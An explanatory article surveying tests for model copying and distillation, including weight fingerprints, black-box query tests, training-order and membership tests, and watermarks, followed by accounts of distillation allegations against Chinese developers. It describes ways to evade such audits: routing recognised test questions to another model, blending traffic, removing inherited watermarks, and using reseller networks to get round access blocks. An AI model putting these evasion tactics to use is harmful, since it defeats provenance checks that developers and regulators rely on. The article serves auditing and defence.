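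Tong et al. criticise earlier evaluations on similar grounds. They say most check only whether a test can recognise a fine-tune, which is comparatively easy and may give "a false sense of safety". Their method, SeedPrints, looks for biases that a model had before any training. As Li and colleagues describe it, the examiner feeds both models sequences of random vectors in place of real text and records each model's final hidden vector. The examiner then finds the coordinates that are unusually prominent in both models and tests whether their values are more closely related than would be expected by chance.

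Random inputs are useful because models trained on similar text will respond similarly to real sentences, whether or not one is a copy of the other. The models have learned nothing specific about random vectors, so their responses to them should depend more on the weights they started with. Li and colleagues compare hidden vectors instead of predicted tokens, partly because a random sequence of tokens could, in rare cases, appear in the training data.

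Zhang and Goldstein list SeedPrints as able to compare models of different widths but not models with different tokenizers. It also looks for the same coordinates in both models, so reordering or rotating the stream would presumably hide the match unless the examiner undid the change first.

Differences in behaviour are less reliable evidence that two models began from different starting weights. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on identical data and varied either the starting weights or the order of the data. Classifiers could tell the models' texts apart in both cases. Models with the same starting weights can therefore produce distinguishable text, so telling two models' outputs apart does not show that the models are independent.

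Finding a shared start does not quite prove copying either. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they began from the same random weights, even if neither inherited any of the other's training. Published code often sets a default random seed, so two developers who used the same code and architecture could begin with identical weights by accident. Their models should resemble each other only as much as two separate training runs from the same start would, whereas a copy should also contain what the source learned during training. The source's developer can check this by comparing the suspect with checkpoints saved throughout the source's training. A copy of the finished model should most closely resemble the last checkpoints, while a model that shares only the starting weights should most closely resemble the first.

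## Testing a model that can only be queried

The obvious test, measuring how far a model's predictions are from the source's, can mislead even when nobody has tried to hide anything. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Code Llama diverged further from its base model, Llama 2, than the independent first-generation Llama did.

A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

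H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where P and Q are the two models' probabilities for the next token and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result is 0 if the models agree exactly and 1 if they never give any probability to the same token. If one model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. Averaging over many texts gives one number for a pair of models, but that number mixes inheritance with everything else that shapes predictions. Heavy training on code moves a model away from its base, while similar training data brings unrelated models together. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also report that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

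Reordering, rescaling or rotating the weights does not hide a copy from an examiner who can only query it, because the copy's divergence from the source stays at zero, apart from rounding. Changes in behaviour make a copy harder to detect. Fine-tuning alters the answers, and so can a system prompt, which is hidden text that a provider puts before the user's. Many providers also wrap each query in a chat template, which adds markers to separate the turns of a conversation. Sampling settings also affect which tokens the model chooses. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the more likely token.

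### From answers to a verdict

Most black-box tests follow the same procedure:

1. Choose prompts on which related models should agree and unrelated models should not.
2. Send them to the source and the suspect, repeating each prompt if the answers vary.
3. Score the agreement, and compute the same score for unrelated models, called controls.
4. Use the controls' scores to set a threshold, and flag the suspect if it scores higher.

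The methods differ most in the first step, because the choice of prompts determines how much of the agreement comes from inheritance.

### Agreement on ordinary prompts

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses random unfinished sentences as prompts and compares only the first token of each reply. It avoids openings such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way. The score is the share of prompts on which two models choose the same token. If the suspect samples its answers at random, the examiner can repeat a prompt and take the most frequent token.

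No fixed rate of agreement is suspicious, because agreement depends on the prompts' subject and on how much the suspect has been fine-tuned. Nikolić and colleagues therefore test whether the suspect agrees with the source more often than with every control. Suppose the suspect matches the source on 450 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 400. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.425 × 0.575/1,000), or about 0.022, so the difference of 0.05 is 2.26 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.012. The same rates on 3,000 prompts would give a p-value of about 0.00005.

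Each control gives its own p-value, and the Holm–Bonferroni method sets a separate limit for each. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. A p-value of 0.012 for the closest control can therefore pass if the other nine are low enough.

This procedure allows at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding, from a lucky choice of prompts, that the suspect agrees with the source more than with every control. It does not limit the chance that the suspect does agree more with the source, but for some reason other than descent. Nikolić and colleagues' results on two collections of models show the difference. In these results, precision is the share of flagged models that the test traces correctly, and recall is the true-positive rate.

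| Prompts | Precision, models of 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, smaller models | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Using more prompts slightly lowers precision, because a larger sample also detects small but real similarities between models that are not parent and child. If the false accusations came from chance, more prompts would remove them.

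The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls, precision dropped to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. A coding model's outputs will match another coding model's more often than they match those of general-purpose controls, whether or not the two coding models share any weights, so an examiner should choose controls built for the same task as the source model.

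### Prompts optimised on the source

Ordinary prompts spend many queries on questions that reveal little. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, instead construct prompts that expose arbitrary preferences of the source. Their method, LLMPrint, picks a pair of tokens and starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". A search algorithm then adds a suffix and changes its tokens one at a time to minimise

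−ln q + α|a − b| + β max(0, ln Σeᶻ − a).

Here a and b are the source's scores for the two tokens, q is the first token's share of their combined probability, and the sum covers the scores z of all other tokens. The first term favours the first token, and the second keeps the preference slight. For α below 0.5, these two terms balance at q = 1 − α, so α = 0.3 sets a target of 70 to 30. The last term keeps other tokens from taking too much probability from the pair.

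A slight preference between two arbitrary words is unlikely to reflect anything that all good models learn, but it is also easy to misread. If a suspect produces the first token 30% of the time and the second 20%, the second will still appear more often in about 7% of 100-try samples. Hu and colleagues use 300 prompts with 100 tries each, record which token of each pair is more frequent, and count how often the suspect's preference matches the source's. They set the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the average score for unrelated models. The implied false-positive rate is accurate only if the scores of unrelated models follow a bell curve and the controls represent those models well.

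Using only text replies, the test detected 87% to 96% of fine-tuned descendants and 81% to 98% of quantised ones across five base models, with false-positive rates of at most 1.5%. For three of the five bases, it did worse on quantised models than on fine-tuned ones. This is surprising because quantisation usually changes a model less, but rounding might be enough to reverse some of the slight preferences. Many of the fine-tuned models it missed had lost much of their base's ability. Finding the prompts for an 8-billion-weight model took about 60 hours on one graphics card and required the source model's weights.

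### Shared wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to reduce the effect of wording, since two replies can phrase an answer differently and still pick the same option. Correct answers are poor evidence of descent because good models share them, so *Stemma* looks for questions that the source model consistently gets wrong.

It starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and asks each one four times with the options rotated, so that every option appears once under each letter. It then keeps questions that meet four conditions:

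- The source picks the same option wherever it appears.
- The source prefers that option by a clear margin, so that a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change it.
- The option is wrong.
- An unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, rarely picks it.

Stemma ranks these questions by the third model's disagreement and the source's margin, and keeps the top 40. The suspect answers each question in all four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 replies that match the source's choice. An unreadable reply counts as a mismatch.

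Selecting the questions makes it much easier to tell a derived model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as its base model on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched that base model on 21. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10.

The main benchmark has seven families of eight models. Two models from each family served as sources, and each was compared with the other 55 models, giving 770 pairs, 98 of them related. Stemma's AUC, the chance that a related pair outscores an unrelated one, was 0.967. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). That limit allows only six false alarms among the 672 unrelated pairs, so a few unusual models could change the result noticeably. Two fine-tunes of the same base also count as related, so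 a high score does not show which model came first. Training on the source's outputs could also pass on its mistakes.

### How answers change when the prompt does

Another approach compares how models react to small edits to a prompt. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that these reactions carry more information about the weights than the answers do. They prove a version of this for a single unit, f(WX + K), with a random input X. Under a first-order approximation, the rate at which the output changes with X carries more than four times as much information about W as the output itself. But the proof treats X as unseen, while an examiner chooses the prompts and knows them exactly, so it at best motivates ZeroPrint, the method they build on it.

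Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, developed the idea further. They took four programming prompts and made four edited versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Both models answer every version ten times. A text encoder turns each answer into a vector, and averaging the ten vectors reduces the effect of random sampling. Subtracting the average for the original prompt from the average for an edited one gives the response change, which they scale to length 1. The score is

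(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)·(tᵢ − t̄),

where rᵢ and tᵢ are the source's and suspect's changes for edit i, r̄ and t̄ are their averages, and K is 16.

Subtracting the averages removes the part of a model's reaction that is the same for every edit. Suppose the source's changes for two edits are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and the suspect has the same two changes in the opposite order. Comparing them directly gives an average cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, but this mild resemblance comes only from the 0.8 common to all the changes. Subtracting the averages leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6) for the source and the reverse for the suspect. The score is then −0.36, because the models react in opposite ways to the specific edits.

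### Results under the same conditions

Han and colleagues tested SetPrint on LeaFBench, the benchmark that accompanies the survey *SoK*. They used 13 source models and 149 targets, which included fine-tunes, quantised versions, models with altered sampling settings and unrelated models. SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and detected 40.3% of derived models at a false-positive rate of 1%. In their own run of ZeroPrint, the AUC was 0.721 and the detection rate was 32.0%. LLM DNA, which here used a classifier trained on labelled examples, had a higher AUC of 0.806 but detected only 29.2%. When they randomly re-paired the edits between the two models, SetPrint's AUC fell to 0.494, no better than guessing, so its signal comes from how models react to particular edits.

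SetPrint's 0.776 and Stemma's 0.967 come from different benchmarks, and neither paper tests the other's method. Zhang and colleagues did run four older methods on Stemma's 770 pairs, including LLMmap, which trains a model to recognise others from their replies to selected questions:

| Method | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% |
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | 0.556 | 19.4% |
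| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Much of this gap comes from the chat template. The pretrained sources received plain text, while many suspect models received the same prompts inside a template. When all the models received plain text, next-token agreement had an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.965 for Stemma. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Stemma still detected 89.8% of related pairs, compared with 81.6% for the best rival method. An examiner who can control the prompt format therefore has good reason to use next-token agreement, the simpler test, as well.

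The template doesn't fully explain why LLMPrint performed so poorly. Even for instruction-tuned sources, where the formats matched better, it detected only 14.3% of related pairs, far fewer than Hu and colleagues reported. The two papers used different models and sampling settings, and someone would have to vary these separately to find the cause.

Changing the system prompt, sampling settings or access to retrieved documents had little effect on Stemma's performance. Its AUC was 0.995 across 1,260 pairs involving such changes.

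### Tests that use the order of the training data

All the methods so far have to distinguish inheritance from similar training. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of the training examples, which two training runs on the same data do not share. Language models retain recent examples slightly better than earlier ones. If the source's developer shuffled the data, an independent model should have no tendency to do better on the examples that came late in the source's run.

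The examiner obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of many passages from the source model's training data. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the examiner divides each probability by the one that an independent reference model assigns to the same passage. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between the logarithm of this ratio and the passage's position in the training order. Shuffling the positions would show what values to expect by chance, as shuffling hidden units does in a weight test, but a standard formula gives the p-value without shuffling.

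The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but there are many passages to test. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value below 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with published training data. For 25 of 29 Pythia fine-tunes, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸. Three of the four exceptions had become much worse at predicting general text than their base models. All 12 OLMo fine-tunes had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. The model showed no correlation with the order of that version (p = 0.91), but a very strong one with the order of the original data (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

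The p-values are valid whatever the data contain, provided that the developer really shuffled the data and that the reference model is independent. A third party should also insist on a record of the order made before the developer saw the suspect's probabilities, because a developer who wrote it afterwards could produce any p-value. The test checks whether the suspect is independent of the source's whole training run, so a model that picked up traces of the order from the source's outputs would also fail, even if it inherited no weights.

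The same idea can work when the examiner has only text that the suspect has already written, but it needs either a lot of text or extra training runs. One version finds eight-token phrases in the text that also occur in the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from examples late in the training order. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of output and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. A second version repeats the last part of the source's training several times in different orders, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the model trained in the real order. On very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001, but the test lost its power after the suspect's maker fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% of the amount of data used in the original training.

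### Sets of possible ancestors

A suspect model may have several ancestors, such as a base model and a fine-tune of it, and naming only the closest one would miss the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of candidates instead. The method measures each candidate's average distance from the suspect, for example the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ. It then repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt to test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest.

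Suppose five candidates have distances of 0.40, 0.55, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. With enough prompts, the procedure should separate the first candidate from the rest, then the second. If the remaining three are too similar to separate, it stops and returns the first two.

Qiu and colleagues state that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor with at least 95% probability, or another level the examiner chooses. The theorem requires independently sampled prompts, but its proof also needs the stronger assumption that all true ancestors are equally close to the tested model, because it defines them as the candidates with the smallest expected distance. The paper's own measurements contradict this, because similarity falls with each generation and a grandparent is usually further away than a parent. The pool must also contain unrelated models, because if it held only two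 equally close ancestors, neither would stand out and the set would be empty.

The method's test results are stronger than its proof. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. This supports using the method to shorten a list of suspects, but the 95% success rate was measured on models of up to about 3 billion weights and isn't guaranteed to hold in any given dispute.

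Qiu and colleagues also propose using the first p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score", with high values supporting a developer's claim of independence. This overstates the evidence, because the p-value will also be high if the true source is missing from the pool or if fine-tuning has removed most of the resemblance.

### What a provider can withhold

Black-box tests need different things from the two sides:

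| Test | Needed from the source | Needed from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | Answers to prompts | 500 to 3,000 single tokens |
| LLMPrint | The weights | 30,000 single tokens |
| Stemma | Scores for the next token | 160 short answers, after a brief calibration |
| SetPrint | Answers to prompts | 200 replies of up to 512 tokens |
| Training order | Training data in order | Probabilities for 100,000 or more passages |
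| Provenance set | Answers from every candidate | Usually 15,000 to 100,000 single tokens |

A provider can limit the number of queries, which affects the training-order test, provenance sets and LLMPrint most. It can also withhold probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the training-order test still works if the examiner estimates the probabilities from the tokens the suspect model returns. But a provider that accepts only chat messages may not let the examiner request the continuation of an exact passage.

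Deliberate interference is harder to handle. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, study companies that resell access to other developers' models and may secretly substitute cheaper ones. Such a company can recognise a published set of test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Similarly, a provider hiding a copy could send recognised questions to an unrelated model. Stemma is vulnerable to this because its questions come from a public test, and Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing in private ones.

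A provider that doesn't recognise the questions can still blur the result by sending some requests to another model. If a copy would match the source on 90% of Stemma's answers and an unrelated model on 25%, sending half the requests to each would give about 58%. To counter this, Fang and colleagues generate new, ordinary-looking questions about obscure numerical facts and keep those that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly. They then measure how often the genuine model's answers to the same question differ, and flag a service whose answers differ from the genuine model's significantly more often. Across 16 commercial models, this test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense, with no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine models. In simulations of mixed traffic, a version of the test detected 95% of cases when as little as 15% of requests went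 to a substitute.

This test does not check for descent, since a fine-tuned copy would also disagree with its source and count as different. But the questions are easy to replace, which makes them harder for a provider to recognise. Stemma's approach could use private questions in the same way. An examiner should also keep dated copies of every reply, because the provider can replace the model once an accusation becomes public.

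## Detecting training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A developer that runs the teacher itself can use the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. Training then minimises

−Σ p(v) ln q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The sum is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Customers of a commercial model usually receive only text, but they can train on that too, by minimising −ln q(v) for whichever token v the teacher wrote. The teacher writes v with probability p(v), so the average over many replies is the same sum. A student can therefore learn the same thing from text as from probabilities, but it needs more examples.

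Training on a teacher's outputs does not involve copying its weights, so if the student started from its own random weights, a weight comparison should find no link between the two models. Zhu and colleagues could still detect retrained layers, but those layers had learned from the internal outputs of individual layers, which a customer never sees. The evidence therefore has to come from the provider's records of who collected outputs, or from the student's behaviour. The US think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also gets around the security measures that protect weights from theft.

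### Linking accounts to a developer

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, breaks down the more than 16 million Claude exchanges that the company accuses three Chinese rivals of collecting:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence cited for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
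| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. One busy programmer could produce that many, so per-account limits would not have stopped the collection. The provider has to find accounts that act together. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in a coordinated pattern.

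Finding a group of accounts does not identify the people behind it, because many of them buy access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To identify the company responsible, Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. The timing of traffic also helped, as when nearly half of the traffic in MiniMax's campaign moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

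Metadata that leads to a named researcher is strong evidence, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the records, so outsiders cannot check those conclusions. Not every request from a rival company produces training data, either, since its programmers may be using Claude to write software.

OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI extended the accusations to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's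 awareness. It also describes resellers known as "transfer stations" and systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The original R1 came out in January 2025, so it cannot have been trained on the outputs of those three models. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, and the advisory may have confused the versions. The mistake doesn't refute the wider allegation, but it is a good reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

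### Cutting off the supply

On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced the data taken by distillers by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text Claude writes while working through a problem. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the safeguards, which include limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, usage caps, bans and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

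The reduction covers only the extraction that Anthropic can recognise, not ordinary answers, which are also useful for training. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some developers also buy logs of conversations from services whose customers had used the models legitimately. The provider could not detect such a purchase from patterns among its accounts.

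### Replies and the case for distillation

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, replied on 27 July that the accusations lacked any factual or legal basis, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the ministry both rejected the accusation and called the practice widespread. Both claims can be true, since a particular company may not have engaged in a common practice, but the practice being common doesn't support the ministry's denial.

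Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that helps models learn from one another. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. In October, Anthropic alleged, among other things, that Z.AI had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's claims.

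Reports about US companies support the ministry's point about common practice. Elon Musk testified that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to fraudulent accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breaches of the terms of use. Proof that a student model learned from a teacher would therefore not establish wrongdoing without evidence of how its developer got the outputs.

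### From collected outputs to a trained model

A provider's logs also don't show how a company used the outputs. The quantities are large enough for training, since DeepSeek made its R1 distillations with about 800,000 examples and Anthropic attributes many times that number to MiniMax. But a company may collect outputs only for comparison, or use them in an experimental model that it never releases.

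A student model may also learn from a teacher without copying its words. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics and used the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. The student then trains on its own text and the teacher contributes only the scores, so searching the student for Claude's sentences would not detect this training.

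Conversely, a model can learn from a teacher's outputs even if its developer never queried the teacher. CNAS notes that once one company has distilled a model, others can distil from that company's model. A trace of Claude in a student could therefore have come through several intermediate models, and testing the student alone cannot distinguish this from direct collection of Claude's outputs.

### Testing for particular replies

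A membership test is used to determine whether a model was trained on a particular passage. The simplest version checks whether the model predicts the passage unusually well, but a passage can also be predictable because it is simple or because similar text is common on the web.

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed dataset inference, which combines many weak signals, in 2021. The language-model version, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), scores passages with several membership tests and compares the suspected set with a held-out set of the same kind. It distinguished training text from held-out text in the Pile, a public training dataset, with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives.

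A test on many passages can detect a training effect that is too small to detect in one. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.02 lower on text it trained on than on other text, and the loss on individual passages has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 passages of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.07, which is much larger than the effect. With 10,000 of each kind, it is about 0.007, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.002.

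It is hard to find a held-out set that differs from the suspected one only in that the model did not train on it. A provider investigating distillation has the replies it sent to the suspected accounts, and if it still runs the same model, it can create a held-out set by generating a second reply to each prompt and keeping it private. Both replies come from the same teacher with the same settings, so a student that never trained on the sent replies should give them the higher probability about half the time. If the student does so for 5,150 of 10,000 unrelated prompts, that is three standard deviations above the expected 5,000, and the p-value is about 0.001. A similar writing style would not produce this result, because both replies have the teacher's style.

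Such a test requires the student's probabilities, which are easy to obtain if its weights are public. It also assumes that the replies didn't reach the student some other way, such as through a reseller's customer who posted them online.

Rewording is a bigger obstacle. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a dispute in which the developer may have paraphrased the text before training and the judge cannot see the training data. They require a test's score to change by less than a fixed amount when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. If the threshold is 0.7, and a passage scores 0.9 after training on the original but 0.5 after training on a paraphrase, the verdict depends on which wording the developer used.

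Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on text from five collections, and separately on paraphrases of that text written by three other models. Nine membership tests found signals after training on the originals, but their performance dropped sharply after training on the paraphrases, although some signal remained in certain settings. They conclude that such tests are not enough evidence on their own. Their models trained on each text three times, whereas pretraining typically uses a passage once, which makes detection even harder.

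Another approach compares whole collections of text rather than individual passages. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, consider a developer who secretly fine-tunes Qwen3-4B on 7,000 real conversations between doctors and patients, then claims to have used conversations written by ChatGPT. On a standard membership score, where lower values indicate training data, the real conversations scored 0.411 after the developer paraphrased them, while ChatGPT's scored 0.115, so the test wrongly identified ChatGPT's conversations as the training data. Huang and colleagues attribute this error to the simplicity of ChatGPT's text, which a model can predict easily even if it never trained on it.

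The method has the suspect model generate its own instructions and answers, then compares them with each collection in meaning and word choice. Distinctive words such as "ChatDoctor" and "query" still appeared in the model's outputs after paraphrasing. They also appeared when the developer fine-tuned a teacher on the real conversations and distilled it into a student using ChatGPT's conversations. The method outperformed earlier ones in medical and legal tests. But a match identifies a kind of text, not a specific collection, so training on another clinic's conversations with the same conventions could also produce a match. The problem is worse for a general chatbot, because the web now contains a great deal of text that the teacher generated.

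### Choosing among possible teachers

Teacher attribution compares a student model with a list of candidate teachers to find the one it most resembles. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that overlap in exact phrases was an unreliable guide, but that students tended to copy their teachers' patterns of parts of speech. A student can keep these patterns while writing about different things. For example, "a careful review of the evidence" and "a sudden change in the weather" share no phrase, but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, noun.

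A method that must choose a teacher from a list will pick one even if the real teacher isn't on it. The examiner therefore needs students with known teachers, models trained without a teacher, and a threshold below which the answer is "unknown". Two teachers will also be hard to tell apart if they learned from each other's outputs or from the same writers.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

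A provider can avoid much of this ambiguity by watermarking its text in advance. In one common scheme, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into "green" and "red" tokens before generating each new token, then slightly raises the probability of the green ones. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

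A student trained on enough of this text picks up some of the teacher's bias toward green tokens. If green tokens often followed "in the early" in the teacher's replies, the student becomes a little more likely to produce them there too. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had access to the student's weights and detected such traces with p-values below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked.

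The calculation is simple. If a share γ of tokens is green by chance, and the examiner counts g green tokens among n, the test statistic is

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half the tokens are green by chance, and training has raised the student's rate to just 50.5%:

| Tokens scored | Expected green | Observed green | z | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
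| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,500 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 505,000 | 10.0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

An excess of half a percentage point is undetectable in a single reply, but chance is not a plausible explanation for it over a million tokens. If the excess were half as large, the examiner would need four times as many tokens to get the same z-score.

The formula assumes that each token is independent evidence. A student that writes "as well as" a thousand times shows the same preference each time, so the examiner should count each combination of context and next token only once. The prompts must also contain no watermarked text that the student could copy. With these precautions, the p-value is sound, because the secret key is random and a student that never encountered the watermark would favour its green tokens only by chance.

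A provider must add the watermark before the outputs are collected, so it cannot use this method to investigate training on older, unwatermarked outputs. Pan and colleagues (2025) also showed, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, that a determined developer can remove the inherited trace and keep most of what the student learned. Failing to find the trace is therefore only weak evidence that the developer did not train on the provider's outputs. Finding it shows that watermarked text reached the student, though perhaps through a public dataset or another company's model. A provider could narrow down the source by using a separate key for replies to each suspected network of accounts. The US advisory already recommends subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, though the aim is to make the replies less useful for training.

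### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

A student model can pick up some of a teacher model's traits by training on unrelated text the teacher wrote, but mainly when the two models share starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

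They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and adding a small change Δ to those weights produces the teacher. For a given input, let J be the row of numbers that measure how much the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to close that gap moves the student's weights in proportion to (JΔ)Jᵀ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to (JΔ)², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input.

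For example, if J is (1, 2) and Δ is (3, −1), the gap is 3 − 2 = 1. The student moves along (1, 2), whose dot product with Δ is 1. A student with other starting weights might have a J of (−1, 2) and the same gap to close. It would move along (−1, 2), whose dot product with Δ is −5, so it would learn the right output while moving away from the teacher's change.

These experiments suggest a test for whether two models share an origin. An examiner could give the source model an arbitrary preference, have it write unrelated text, and fine-tune the suspect on that text. If the suspect picked up the preference, the two models would probably share starting weights. That would be evidence of inherited weights, the first kind of copying, but would not show that the suspect had previously trained on the source's outputs. In distillation between companies, by contrast, a student with its own random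 starting weights should pick up mainly what the teacher's text actually expresses, such as its style, facts and methods of reasoning.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that he also described an internal platform for switching access methods to avoid detection. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, describes researchers objecting that Kratsios had offered no justification and that a model's output is not copyrighted.

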